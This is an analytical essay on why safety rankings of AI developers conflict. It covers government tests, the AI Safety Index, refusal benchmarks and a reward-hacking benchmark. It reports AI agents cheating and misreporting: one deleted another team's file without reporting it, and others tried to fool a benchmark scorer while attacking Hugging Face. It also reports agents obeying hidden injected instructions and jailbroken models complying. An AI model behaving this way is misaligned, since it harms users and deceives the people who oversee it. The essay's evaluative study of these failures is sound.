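The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, compared three DeepSeek models with American ones in September 2025. It tested agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions in a web page or email make an AI agent act against its user. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as the leading American models. When CAISI used a common technique for getting round refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American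 models.

Those results should worry buyers in any country, because an agent that obeys a stranger's email can leak a hospital's records even if the model runs on local computers. CAISI also counted how often the models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, and found that DeepSeek's did so four times as often as the American models. This is useful to someone who wants accurate answers about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square. But CAISI ran no matching test for misleading American narratives, so its results can't support a general claim that the American models are free of state influence.

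CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking later in 2025 and found it heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English. A single censorship score would have hidden that difference. By 2026, American and British testers were more concerned with Kimi K3's willingness to attempt offensive hacking.

CAISI's duties include promoting American AI, so it is not neutral. Its security results are still stronger evidence than a developer's own tests, because it described its methods and anyone can download the DeepSeek models and repeat the tests. A buyer should consider the hijacking and misuse results separately from the count of narratives.

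### China's own safety rules

Chinese law requires generative AI services to protect China's national interests. The government's 2023 rules for public services require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that could subvert state power or damage national unity. Services that can influence public opinion need a security assessment. A 2024 technical standard explains how to test whether a model meets these requirements. Developers must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those that testers select. It must also refuse no more than 5 per cent of a second set of questions that it should answer, some of which are about China's political system.

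The second requirement stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses everything. But a model that declines to discuss the 1989 killings in Tiananmen Square passes the Chinese government's test and loses marks on the US government's, and both governments can describe their result as safety.

The rules partly overlap. China's standard also covers discrimination, privacy and commercial violations. The second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025 as guidance rather than binding law, discusses loss of control and the spread of knowledge about weapons. Chinese and American officials could compare tests for those dangers without agreeing about politics.

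### From safety institutes to the White House Accord

Governments have also changed what they call this work. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025, the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and he told CAISI to assess foreign AI for backdoors and malign influence.

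The new names reflect a narrower job, but both institutes still study catastrophic risk. The British one still tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, and its reports on Kimi and Claude are among the best independent evidence available. The change reduced work on bias and discrimination more. When a developer cites a government security test as proof of general safety, the body that ran the test may not have examined those harms at all.

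A government can also use national-security powers against its own companies. In June 2026 the US government suspended Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's frontier models. By November the company was offering a successor, Fable 5.2. An order like this raises the same questions as a developer's claim, starting with which harm officials had in mind and whom they meant to protect. It also gives foreign customers reason to worry, because they can lose access to an American product through a US government decision on which they have no vote.

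On September 29, 2026, four days after the appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The commitments are voluntary. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

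The accord borrows outside audits and internal controls from the developers most concerned with catastrophe, since these methods limit what a company can do whoever its customers are. If the auditors can publish their findings, a buyer will learn more from them than from a defence contract. Anthropic is helping to carry out the government's safety accord even though the Pentagon bars its products as a risk to national security.

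## Scoring all the developers on one scale

Few buyers have time to study every company's frameworks, test results and contracts, so many will rely on somebody else's ranking. The best known is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute has published four times since November 2024. Anthropic came first in the Summer 2026 edition, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and would still come first after almost any change in how much each part of the index counts. But this result depends on what the institute chose to measure, and other companies come first in rankings that measure other things.

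### How the index works

The index grades nine companies, including three of the four Chinese developers (Moonshot is missing). The institute's staff first gathered evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders to find safety flaws and whether it publishes a whistleblower policy. They stopped gathering evidence on June 3, 2026, so the grades don't reflect the July attack on Hugging Face or anything Anthropic has since disclosed about its own agents.

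The indicators fall into six domains. Seven outside experts, most of them professors, gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute turned the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged the experts' numbers within each domain, and then averaged the six domains.

| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
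|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
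| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Small differences between these scores mean very little. If one of five experts grading a domain raised a company from D to D+, a difference of 0.3 points, the company's overall score would rise by 0.01 (0.3 ÷ 5 ÷ 6). That equals Z.ai's lead over Alibaba, while Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is 38 times as large. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how far the experts disagreed.

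The experts graded each company against fixed standards, and the highest overall grade was Anthropic's C+. In existential safety, which covers preparations for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, no company got above a D+. One reviewer complained that companies were "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when they differed only marginally on the largest risks. Anthropic could truthfully advertise that it came first, but a customer could easily take that to mean the experts thought it was safe.

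The Future of Life Institute has strong views of its own. It organised the 2023 pause letter that Musk signed, and in October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. One of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed the 2025 statement. The institute says it wants the index to put "reputational pressure" on companies. Some of its reviewers are just as blunt. In a comment on the institute's website, David Krueger of the University of Montreal called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous".

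These views probably lower everyone's grades, and they hurt companies like Mistral that play down the risk of catastrophe. They don't obviously favour Anthropic over OpenAI, since both are racing to build what the institute wants to ban. xAI got an F even though its founder, Elon Musk, gave the institute $10 million in 2015.

A bigger problem is that the index depends on what companies reveal. The institute sent every company a survey, and the four that did not answer, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, ranked last. This is partly because answering the survey is itself an indicator and the answers supplied evidence for others. But a company with few safety practices also has less reason to answer. The institute admits it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice, so a low grade can mean either.

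### What changing the weights does

A reader who thinks some domains matter more than others can weight them differently. Of the top two companies, Anthropic has a letter grade equal to or better than OpenAI's in all six domains, so no weighting of these grades can put OpenAI ahead. The two would tie if the reader counted only risk assessment and existential safety.

OpenAI has the higher underlying score in risk assessment, though the letter grades don't show it. The experts credited it with testing for a broader range of dangers and using a more varied group of outside testers. The institute gives a letter only when a score reaches that letter's value, which is why 2.66 is a C+ and not a B- (2.7). If it graded the domains the same way, both companies scored between 2.3 and 2.7 in risk assessment, so OpenAI's lead is less than 0.4.

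On this evidence, OpenAI would come first only if risk assessment, the domain that covers testing for dangerous capabilities, had more than half the weight. Across all six domains, OpenAI is 2.28 points behind in total (6 × 0.38). If it leads by 0.4 in risk assessment, it must trail by 2.68 in the other five, or about 0.54 in each on average. If risk assessment has a weight of *w* and the other domains share the rest equally, OpenAI comes first only if 0.4*w* is greater than 0.54(1 − *w*), which requires *w* to be above 57 per cent. If OpenAI's lead is only 0.1, the required weight rises to about 83 per cent.

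The choice of weights affects the ranking more lower down the table. A reader concerned only with catastrophe might leave out the grade for current harms, which xAI failed badly because of Grok's sexualised images. Averaging the other five grades gives xAI 0.54, Alibaba 0.48 and Z.ai 0.34, so xAI would rise from seventh place to fifth, above the Chinese developers.

### What the index counts as safe

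Changing the weights cannot add anything the institute left out. Half of the domains (risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety) mainly concern catastrophic risk, which is what Anthropic means by safety. Truth-seeking gets much less coverage. If an expert weighted everything equally, the MASK honesty test would account for about 0.3 per cent of the overall score, because it is one of six tests in one of nine indicators in one of six domains. The institute says its measures of current harms largely miss some harms, including concentration of power.

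Suppose the index had a seventh domain for spreading access to AI. Anthropic has published no model weights and might get an F, while OpenAI has published its gpt-oss models and might get a B-. Adding this one plausible domain would put OpenAI ahead, with an average of 2.34 to Anthropic's 2.28, which no reweighting of the existing grades could do.

Even indicators already in the index can conflict. Publishing a model's weights counts against a developer under the indicator for protecting safeguards, because people who download the model can train its refusals away, but it counts in the developer's favour under user privacy, because a hospital, for example, can run the model on its own machines without sending anyone its records. Both indicators belong to current harms, and each expert decided privately how to balance them. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral all publish the weights of their best models,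 so the experts' decisions affect a third of the companies.

The index also treats military work as a potential current harm, although a national-security advocate would count it as a benefit. The experts praised Anthropic's limits on domestic surveillance but criticised its "questionable military engagements". They did not explicitly weigh any other company's military work. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had made its contracts unusually public, so the experts' assessments partly reflected how much they knew about each company's military work.

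This edition added two indicators, military work and major safety incidents, which make it harder to compare a company's grades over time. The Future of Life Institute gave xAI 1.23 in the summer of 2025, nearly twice its latest score. In between, Grok's safety incidents became more serious, but the institute also began scoring such incidents separately, and xAI stopped answering its survey. Anthropic's score barely changed over the same year, from 2.64 to 2.66.

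An indicator can also reward a company for where it is based. Chinese law requires labels on AI-generated content, so the Chinese developers get credit for watermarking text, while the institute found no text watermarks at Anthropic, Meta, xAI or Mistral. A label required by law is just as useful to users, but it is weaker evidence of the company's own judgement. The experts said that Z.ai's rating mostly reflected Chinese regulation.

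### Why the benchmarks disagree

The index also includes results from several benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for testing models. The experts saw these scores before grading current harms. HELM Safety and AIR-Bench come from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, TrustLLM comes from a group of 45 research institutions, and the last column averages six tests chosen by the Center for AI Safety. The Future of Life Institute collected the results in May 2026 and had none for Meta.

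| Company and model | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Center for AI Safety (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Qwen3.6 Max | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| xAI, Grok 4.3 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| Z.ai, GLM 5.1 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
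| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| Mistral, Mistral Large | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

Alibaba leads one column, Z.ai another and Anthropic the other two. Mistral comes last in all four. Alibaba, Z.ai and Anthropic could therefore each accurately cite a respected test to advertise its model as the safest.

The first two benchmarks mostly reward refusal. AIR-Bench consists of 5,694 requests that break government rules or company policies, such as requests for help with fraud or surveillance, and a model's score is the share it refuses. The results show that Mistral's model complies with many requests it should refuse, but AIR-Bench doesn't test whether a model that scores 0.94 also refuses customers' ordinary questions. The index also gives Gemini an average AIR-Bench score of 0.77, which needs correcting because it is lower than all four category scores it should summarise.

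HELM Safety combines five tests. Three of them again reward refusing harmful requests. The fourth, XSTest, mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program, so a model loses marks for being too cautious. Z.ai's model, which ranked first on AIR-Bench, scored 0.46 on XSTest, the lowest of the eight. Excessive caution could explain only part of that result, because the model also scored lowest on a simple test of refusing plainly harmful requests.

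The fifth test, BBQ, measures social bias with multiple-choice questions that have three possible answers, and it counts only exact matches. Gemini scored 0.00. Random guessing would get about a third of the answers right, so Gemini probably gave its answers in a form that the marking program didn't recognise. The HELM average leaves out this result, which would lower Gemini's average from 0.87 to 0.70. Mistral's score of 0.14 is also worse than guessing, but it counts towards Mistral's average. Dropping BBQ for every model would raise Mistral to about 0.81 and leave Z.ai last, at about 0.77, so Mistral's last place on this benchmark may be due to formatting.

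TrustLLM is broader, with separate parts for truthfulness, safety, fairness, privacy, ethics and robustness. Five of the eight models scored 0.57 or 0.58 overall, so the test hardly separates them. Anthropic leads because of the ethics part, where Claude scored 0.89 and the next best model 0.79. Without that part, Claude and Alibaba's Qwen would be level. Mistral came last overall, despite coming second for truthfulness with 0.51 against Claude's 0.52.

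A model that scores well at refusing one kind of request may not refuse another. Alibaba's model leads HELM Safety, but it answered 99.5 per cent of the Center for AI Safety's hazardous virology questions. Z.ai's model leads AIR-Bench but answered 98.4 per cent. Claude answered fewer than half. A school choosing a chatbot might reasonably care more about the ordinary misuse covered by the first two benchmarks, but someone worried about pandemics should look at the virology result first.

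Averages can also hide missing tests. Alibaba's average of 56.3 covers only five of the six tests in the last column, because the dashboard has no result for Alibaba on resistance to attacks on AI agents. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all scored about 90 on that test, where lower is better. If Alibaba had also scored about 90, its average would be about 62, and it would drop from fifth place to seventh.

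### When a safety score measures ability

A model can also do well on a safety test because it is more capable in general. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues gave each model a single score for general ability, based on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and found that results on many safety benchmarks correlated closely with it. TruthfulQA, for example, tests for common misconceptions, and a model that knows more avoids more of them. But on a test of dangerous knowledge, more capable models looked less safe because they knew more.

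Ren and colleagues called this danger "safetywashing". A developer can train a larger model with no new safety work, watch its score on such a benchmark rise, and announce that it has made AI safer. The statement about the score would be true, and users might even benefit from a chatbot that makes fewer factual mistakes. But the higher score doesn't show how the model would behave if somebody pressed it to lie or help with an attack. In comparisons between companies, benchmarks like this also tend to favour the one with the most capable model.

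The Center for AI Safety, whose director Dan Hendrycks worked on that paper, responded by collecting tests that had little connection with general ability, and it gives this as a reason for using them. The tests include MASK, the virology questions, resistance to attacks on agents, and harmful behaviour in text games. The results suggest that this at least partly worked, since Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the most capable models of its time, came sixth of eight, behind models from Z.ai and Alibaba.

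By 2026 a more pressing problem was that developers know which tests outsiders use and can train their models on similar questions until the scores improve. In September, Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the risk of losing control of AI, pointed out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) adds that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report. A benchmark's low correlation with general ability doesn't prevent this, but keeping its questions secret helps.

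### Gray Swan's cheating test

The security company Gray Swan does keep them secret. On December 1, 2026, it launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public website with results from 17 of its own benchmarks. The benchmark that attracted the most attention measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent finds a way to look successful without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free up storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting what it had done.

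Gray Swan put 20 models through 25 scenarios, running each variant five times, and calculated the share of runs in which the agent cheated.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
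| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI's models took the first four places on this test, with Anthropic's best models close behind. The institute ranked the two companies in the opposite order. The gap between them is uncertain, because Gray Swan's range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, and the lower end is close to GPT-6.2 Astra's rate. The gap between these models and Grok 4.7 is far too large to be due to chance.

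Models from the same company vary so much that the test is more informative about products than about developers. Google made the worst model in the table, but also one that cheated less often than Claude Opus 5. A buyer who chose Google or Anthropic because of a headline could get a model that cheats often or one that cheats less. The open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Z.ai's earlier model had the best refusal score on AIR-Bench, so refusing bad requests is evidently a different skill from doing honest work.

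Even cheating on a storage task is a concern, because OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark when they attacked Hugging Face in July. Faisal reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the benchmark's automatic scorer. Five months later, OpenAI's newest models cheat less on Gray Swan's tasks than any other developer's. The company may have fixed much of the problem. It may also have trained its models on similar tasks, which is harder but not impossible when the questions are secret.

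The developers rank differently on Gray Swan's other tests. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, the technique used in CAISI's agent-hijacking tests of DeepSeek's models. An office that lets an agent read incoming mail might care more about this than about cheating.

The ratio between two models' success rates for a single attack exaggerates how differently they would fare against a persistent attacker. For biological weapons, Gray Swan measures how often a single attempt to get past a model's safeguards succeeds. The rate was 2.9 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon, about twice as high. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker who made 50 attempts would succeed at least once about 77 per cent of the time against Astra and about 96 per cent against Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, and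 a developer may ban the attacker long before the fiftieth.

Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of its safety committee. Nothing suggests that this affected the results, and Gray Swan publishes its data for each model, but readers should know about the connection when OpenAI ranks first. Outsiders also can't repeat the tests, because the questions are secret. Publishing the questions would let outsiders check the marking, but it would also let developers train on them.

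### SaferAI's ratings of written policies

The French non-profit SaferAI compares companies' safety frameworks with how older dangerous industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, manage risk. It doesn't test models. Lily Stelling and colleagues set out the method in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) and marked twelve frameworks against 65 criteria under four headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and deciding who inside the company is responsible.

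The frameworks scored between 8 and 35 per cent. Anthropic's scored highest, at 35 per cent, followed by OpenAI's at 33, Meta's at 22, Google DeepMind's at 20 and xAI's at 18. Nearly every company failed to quantify how much risk it would accept, or to say at what point it would pause development. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company which copied the best existing practice on every criterion would reach only 52 per cent, and no company had worked out how to earn the rest.

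SaferAI has since updated its ratings, most recently in July 2026, and the earlier marks describe frameworks that several companies have rewritten. A more lasting weakness is that the method gives marks for a good policy whether or not the company follows it. xAI set the kind of numerical limit on dishonesty that SaferAI looks for, but exceeded it within a week.

SaferAI's ratings and the AI Safety Index are also less independent than they look. For the index's safety frameworks domain, the institute used SaferAI's list of indicators and drew on evidence SaferAI had collected, but had its own experts do the grading. Both put Anthropic first, but they are separate judgments based largely on the same evidence.

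### Risk categories that the law requires

Companies' frameworks would be easier to compare if they all covered the same dangers, and the law has begun to require this. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers' frameworks to cover catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

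The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a similar list. If developers of the most powerful models sign its safety chapter, they must assess four risks: those same weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. They must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

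The effect is visible in the frameworks of xAI and OpenAI, whose leaders rarely agree. Both companies have used California's definition of catastrophic risk, and xAI's current framework covers all four European categories. The code also limits which risks a company can quietly drop. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers tracked in its Preparedness Framework, but three months later it signed the code, which requires it to assess manipulation.

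A reader can now compare the two companies' documents category by category, checking what each company tests for and what it does when it finds something. If one document doesn't cover loss of control, the gap is obvious. Before these rules, a company criticized for such a gap could reply that it had never claimed to manage that danger.

The answers inside each category are still hard to compare. xAI's 2025 framework set a limit that a system should answer fewer than 1 in 20 dangerous requests. OpenAI's framework of the same year set a threshold at giving novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. xAI was measuring what its model would do with safeguards in place, while OpenAI was measuring what its model could do without them. A highly capable model with good filters could therefore meet xAI's limit and still cross OpenAI's threshold. A regulator could not tell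 from either result which company's model was more dangerous.

Some of the new evidence will also stay out of public view, so regulators may soon be able to make comparisons that buyers and journalists can't. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office, usually within 15 days, but the office's yearly summaries will combine the reports and remove the names. Mistral scored much lower in the index because it hasn't published a framework, but as a signatory to the European code it may have to give one to the AI Office.

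Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits. An auditor could run the same biological test on xAI's and OpenAI's models, with and without their safeguards. That would produce four results that can be compared directly, unlike the two companies' incompatible thresholds.

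## Deciding when two claims cannot be ranked

An auditor can run the same biological test on two companies' models and find out which one gives more dangerous help. But no test could settle whether Anthropic is safer than Meta, because Amodei and Zuckerberg disagree about some facts, about how likely and how serious each danger is, and to some extent about what counts as harm. More evidence would help resolve the factual disagreements, but it couldn't determine how much a monopoly matters compared with an epidemic.

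### Facts, weights and values

Whether wide access to capable AI helps defenders more than attackers is a question of fact, and Anthropic took both sides of it in the summer of 2026. In June the US government suspended Claude Fable 5. The Next Web describes this as the first export control aimed at specific AI models instead of chips. Anthropic objected that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same ability, and about 100 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter demanding that the government reverse the ban. In July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Google and OpenAI signed it, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined.

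Unlike a government's suspension of a model, the publication of weights cannot be reversed. The Next Web still treats the two cases as alike, reasoning that a restriction takes a capable model away only from people who follow the rules. Amodei said that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open models, and he described the less capable ones as "a public good".

Researchers could test part of this by comparing how quickly security teams that relied on Fable 5 fixed flaws before and during the suspension, with teams that used other models as a control. If the Fable users slowed down, the restriction hindered defenders. If they didn't, Anthropic was probably right that substitutes were available. In that case attackers could have used them too, and the suspension protected hardly anyone.

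Other disagreements are about forecasts. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), an essay on the website of Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, contrasts people who expect AI to matter about as much as the industrial revolution, and so naturally want all of humanity to share it, with people who think an AI could be able to destroy the world within three years, and so naturally ask why anyone is still building it. The two groups could have the same values, and if they swapped forecasts they might well swap policies. Mowshowitz similarly says that Anthropic looks great if the problems are hard but within reach of its methods, and that things look grim for everyone if the problems are well beyond that reach.

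Forecasts are also about facts, but those facts will be known too late to guide the decision. People can still state how much weight they give each danger and rank policies accordingly, so that someone with a different forecast can redo the ranking.

Some disagreements about safety would remain even if everyone knew exactly what would happen. If an AI system helps an army kill enemy soldiers, a national-security advocate and a pacifist can agree on how many died, but the advocate may say the system worked, while the pacifist says it caused the harm that safety measures should prevent. No ranking of military suppliers by safety will satisfy them both, so whoever makes one has to choose a view of harm and should say which.

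People can easily mistake a difference in priorities for a disagreement of this sort. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute complains that Anthropic's safety policy has always focused too much on possible future catastrophes and too little on harm from current AI, such as ordinary chatbot errors. But Anthropic doesn't deny that errors can hurt people, so she and the company could each state how much weight they give to each kind of harm.

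The argument over "woke AI" mixes facts with values. David Sacks, then President Trump's "AI czar", had accused Anthropic of producing woke AI, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Anthropic replied by citing a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which had found Claude less politically biased than most major rivals. Studies like this can show whether one model leans further than another on a given measure, but not what a neutral answer about abortion would be, since the two sides don't agree on neutral words for what is at stake.

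Most real disputes mix questions of fact with questions of value, which need to be separated. Sacks also accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", which Fortune (2026) explains as using fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. An economist could address the factual question of whether the rules would burden small companies more by estimating compliance costs as a share of revenue. Judging whether a market with few competitors is more dangerous than an unlicensed bioweapons assistant requires forecasts and a decision about how much weight to give each harm. Someone who thinks the state should license dangerous technology, as it licenses nuclear plants, may not regard the loss of competitors as a harm.

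### Five acts that score both ways

The table scores five things a developer might do under each of the four meanings of safety. Each score follows the reasoning of that meaning's advocates and assumes their factual claims are true. The last column marks acts that count as safer under one meaning and less safe under another.

| Act | Lower risk of catastrophe | Truth-seeking | Spreading power | National security | Opposite scores |
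|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding a finished model | Safer | No direct effect | Less safe | Safer, if the home government has access | Catastrophe and security against power |
| Releasing weights | Less safe | Mixed | Safer | Disputed | Catastrophe against power |
| Refusing dangerous requests | Safer | Less safe, on Musk's argument | Less safe | Depends who is asking | Catastrophe against truth and power |
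| Accepting any lawful military use | Less safe | No direct effect | Less safe | Safer | Catastrophe and power against security |
| Pausing | Safer, if rivals pause too | No direct effect | Depends who pauses | Less safe | Catastrophe against security |

Every act has at least one pair of opposite scores, but some of these conflicts are easier to resolve than others. Anyone who accepts that a model can decline a request without lying will see no conflict between refusals and truth-seeking. The security score for open weights is harder to settle. Open weights help rivals, but Chinese developers dominate open-weight development, so restricting American developers could leave allies dependent on Chinese models.

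The disagreement over military use is harder to resolve, because both sides were judging the same refusal and the facts about it were hardly in doubt. Techdirt's *Anthropic’s Statement To The ‘Department Of War’ Reads Like A Hostage Note* (2026) describes Anthropic's limits as "modest ethical guidelines". Hegseth responded to the same limits by declaring the company a supply-chain risk.

Even the people who most fear an AI catastrophe disagree about pausing development. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic on September 9, 2026, over concerns that AI could cause human extinction, and that chief executives of frontier companies soon called for a slowdown. Some people now urge employees who share Coxon's fears to resign too, a policy known as SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander opposes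 SURA and wants to keep open a "plan C", in which careful companies build dangerous AI as early as they can, then use their lead to make it safer before rivals catch up. *Contra Scott on SURA* objects that this amounts to the same thing as an openly domineering plan to win the race, since in both cases people who think they are the good guys speed up.

The truth-seeking column is mostly empty because it concerns what a model is like, while four of the five acts concern who may use a model and when it exists. A developer can make an honest model and either publish it or keep it closed. Honesty is therefore one of the easier things to compare across companies that otherwise disagree.

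### What weights can and cannot do

A small calculation shows how opposite scores turn into opposite rankings. All the numbers are invented. A developer can keep its model closed, which loses 2 points from misuse and 6 from concentration of power, or publish the weights, which loses 7 and 1. Someone who gives misuse a weight of *p*, and concentration of power the remaining 1 − *p*, works out the losses like this:

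- Closed: 2*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 6 − 4*p*
- Open: 7*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 6*p*

The losses are equal when *p* is 0.5. The open policy loses less below that value and the closed policy loses less above it, so two people can accept every number in the example and still choose opposite policies if they put *p* on different sides of 0.5.

They might do better to look for another policy. Suppose the developer first gives the model to defenders and outside institutions, then publishes a version with less dangerous knowledge some months later. If this staged release loses 3 from misuse and 2 from concentration of power, its total is 2 + *p*.

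| Weight on misuse (*p*) | Closed | Open | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.6 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 4.8 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 2.4 | 6.4 | 2.9 |

The staged release has the smallest loss at any weight between 0.2 and 0.8, so people who disagree a good deal about misuse could still agree to it.

The biggest assumption here is that losses from misuse and from concentration of power can be measured in the same unit. Deaths can be counted, at least in principle, but nobody has a unit for living under a company or government that no one can challenge. The weight given to concentration is therefore arbitrary, but it affects the ranking. If concentration counted for twice as much, the closed policy would lose 12 points from it and the open policy 2, and the ranking would flip at about 0.67 instead of 0.5.

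The example also assumes that everyone knows the losses, that they add up, and that neither danger affects the other. But a terrorist attack using an open model might lead a government to take control of all AI, in which case misuse would cause the concentration that the open policy was supposed to prevent. *p* also combines how likely someone thinks a danger is with how much they care about it. A developer that publishes the weights it gives these dangers should say which of the two it means.

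### Rankings with gaps in them

Some options can be ranked even without an agreed unit. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. A closed developer with sloppy security that loses 4 from misuse and 6 from concentration is worse than the closed developer that loses 2 from misuse and 6 from concentration, whichever unit people prefer, unless they don't care about misuse at all.

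The economist Amartya Sen built on this idea in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) and *On Economic Inequality* (1973). When several reasonable measures disagree, Sen suggested keeping the comparisons on which they all agree and leaving the rest open. The resulting partial ranking can still be useful, because someone who can't rank the closed policy against the open one can still rule out the sloppy version.

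Sen's example of the burning of Rome shows that ranking two outcomes sometimes takes little precision. Most people would say that the fire reduced the Romans' total welfare even if Nero enjoyed it. They don't need an exact rate for converting Nero's pleasure into other people's suffering, only some limit on how much that pleasure could count. Similarly, people can choose the staged release while being very unsure of the exchange rate between misuse and concentration. If the two have equal weights, the staged release has the smallest loss as long as a point of concentration is worth between a quarter of a point and four points of misuse.

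Dominance among real companies is more fragile. In the AI Safety Index, Anthropic dominates OpenAI only on the rounded letter grades. Dominance also becomes rarer as the list of criteria grows, because each added criterion gives the losing company another chance to score higher.

In her introduction to *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Practical Reason* (1997), the philosopher Ruth Chang separates two ideas that people often confuse. Values are incommensurable if no common unit measures both, while options are incomparable if no comparison between them is true. Options can therefore be comparable without a common unit. For example, a pandemic that kills a million people is worse than a small rise in the price of a chatbot subscription. Chang also holds that every comparison is made in some respect. "Safer" by itself doesn't specify one, so a claim has to name the harm it refers to.

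In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Chang argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. Many people would say that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other. If they were exactly equal, a slightly more creative Mozart would beat Michelangelo, and that seems wrong. They can hardly be incomparable either, because Mozart was clearly more creative than a hopeless sculptor. If that sculptor improved in small steps until he equaled Michelangelo, it's hard to believe that any one step would make him impossible to compare with Mozart. Chang calls Mozart and Michelangelo "on a par".

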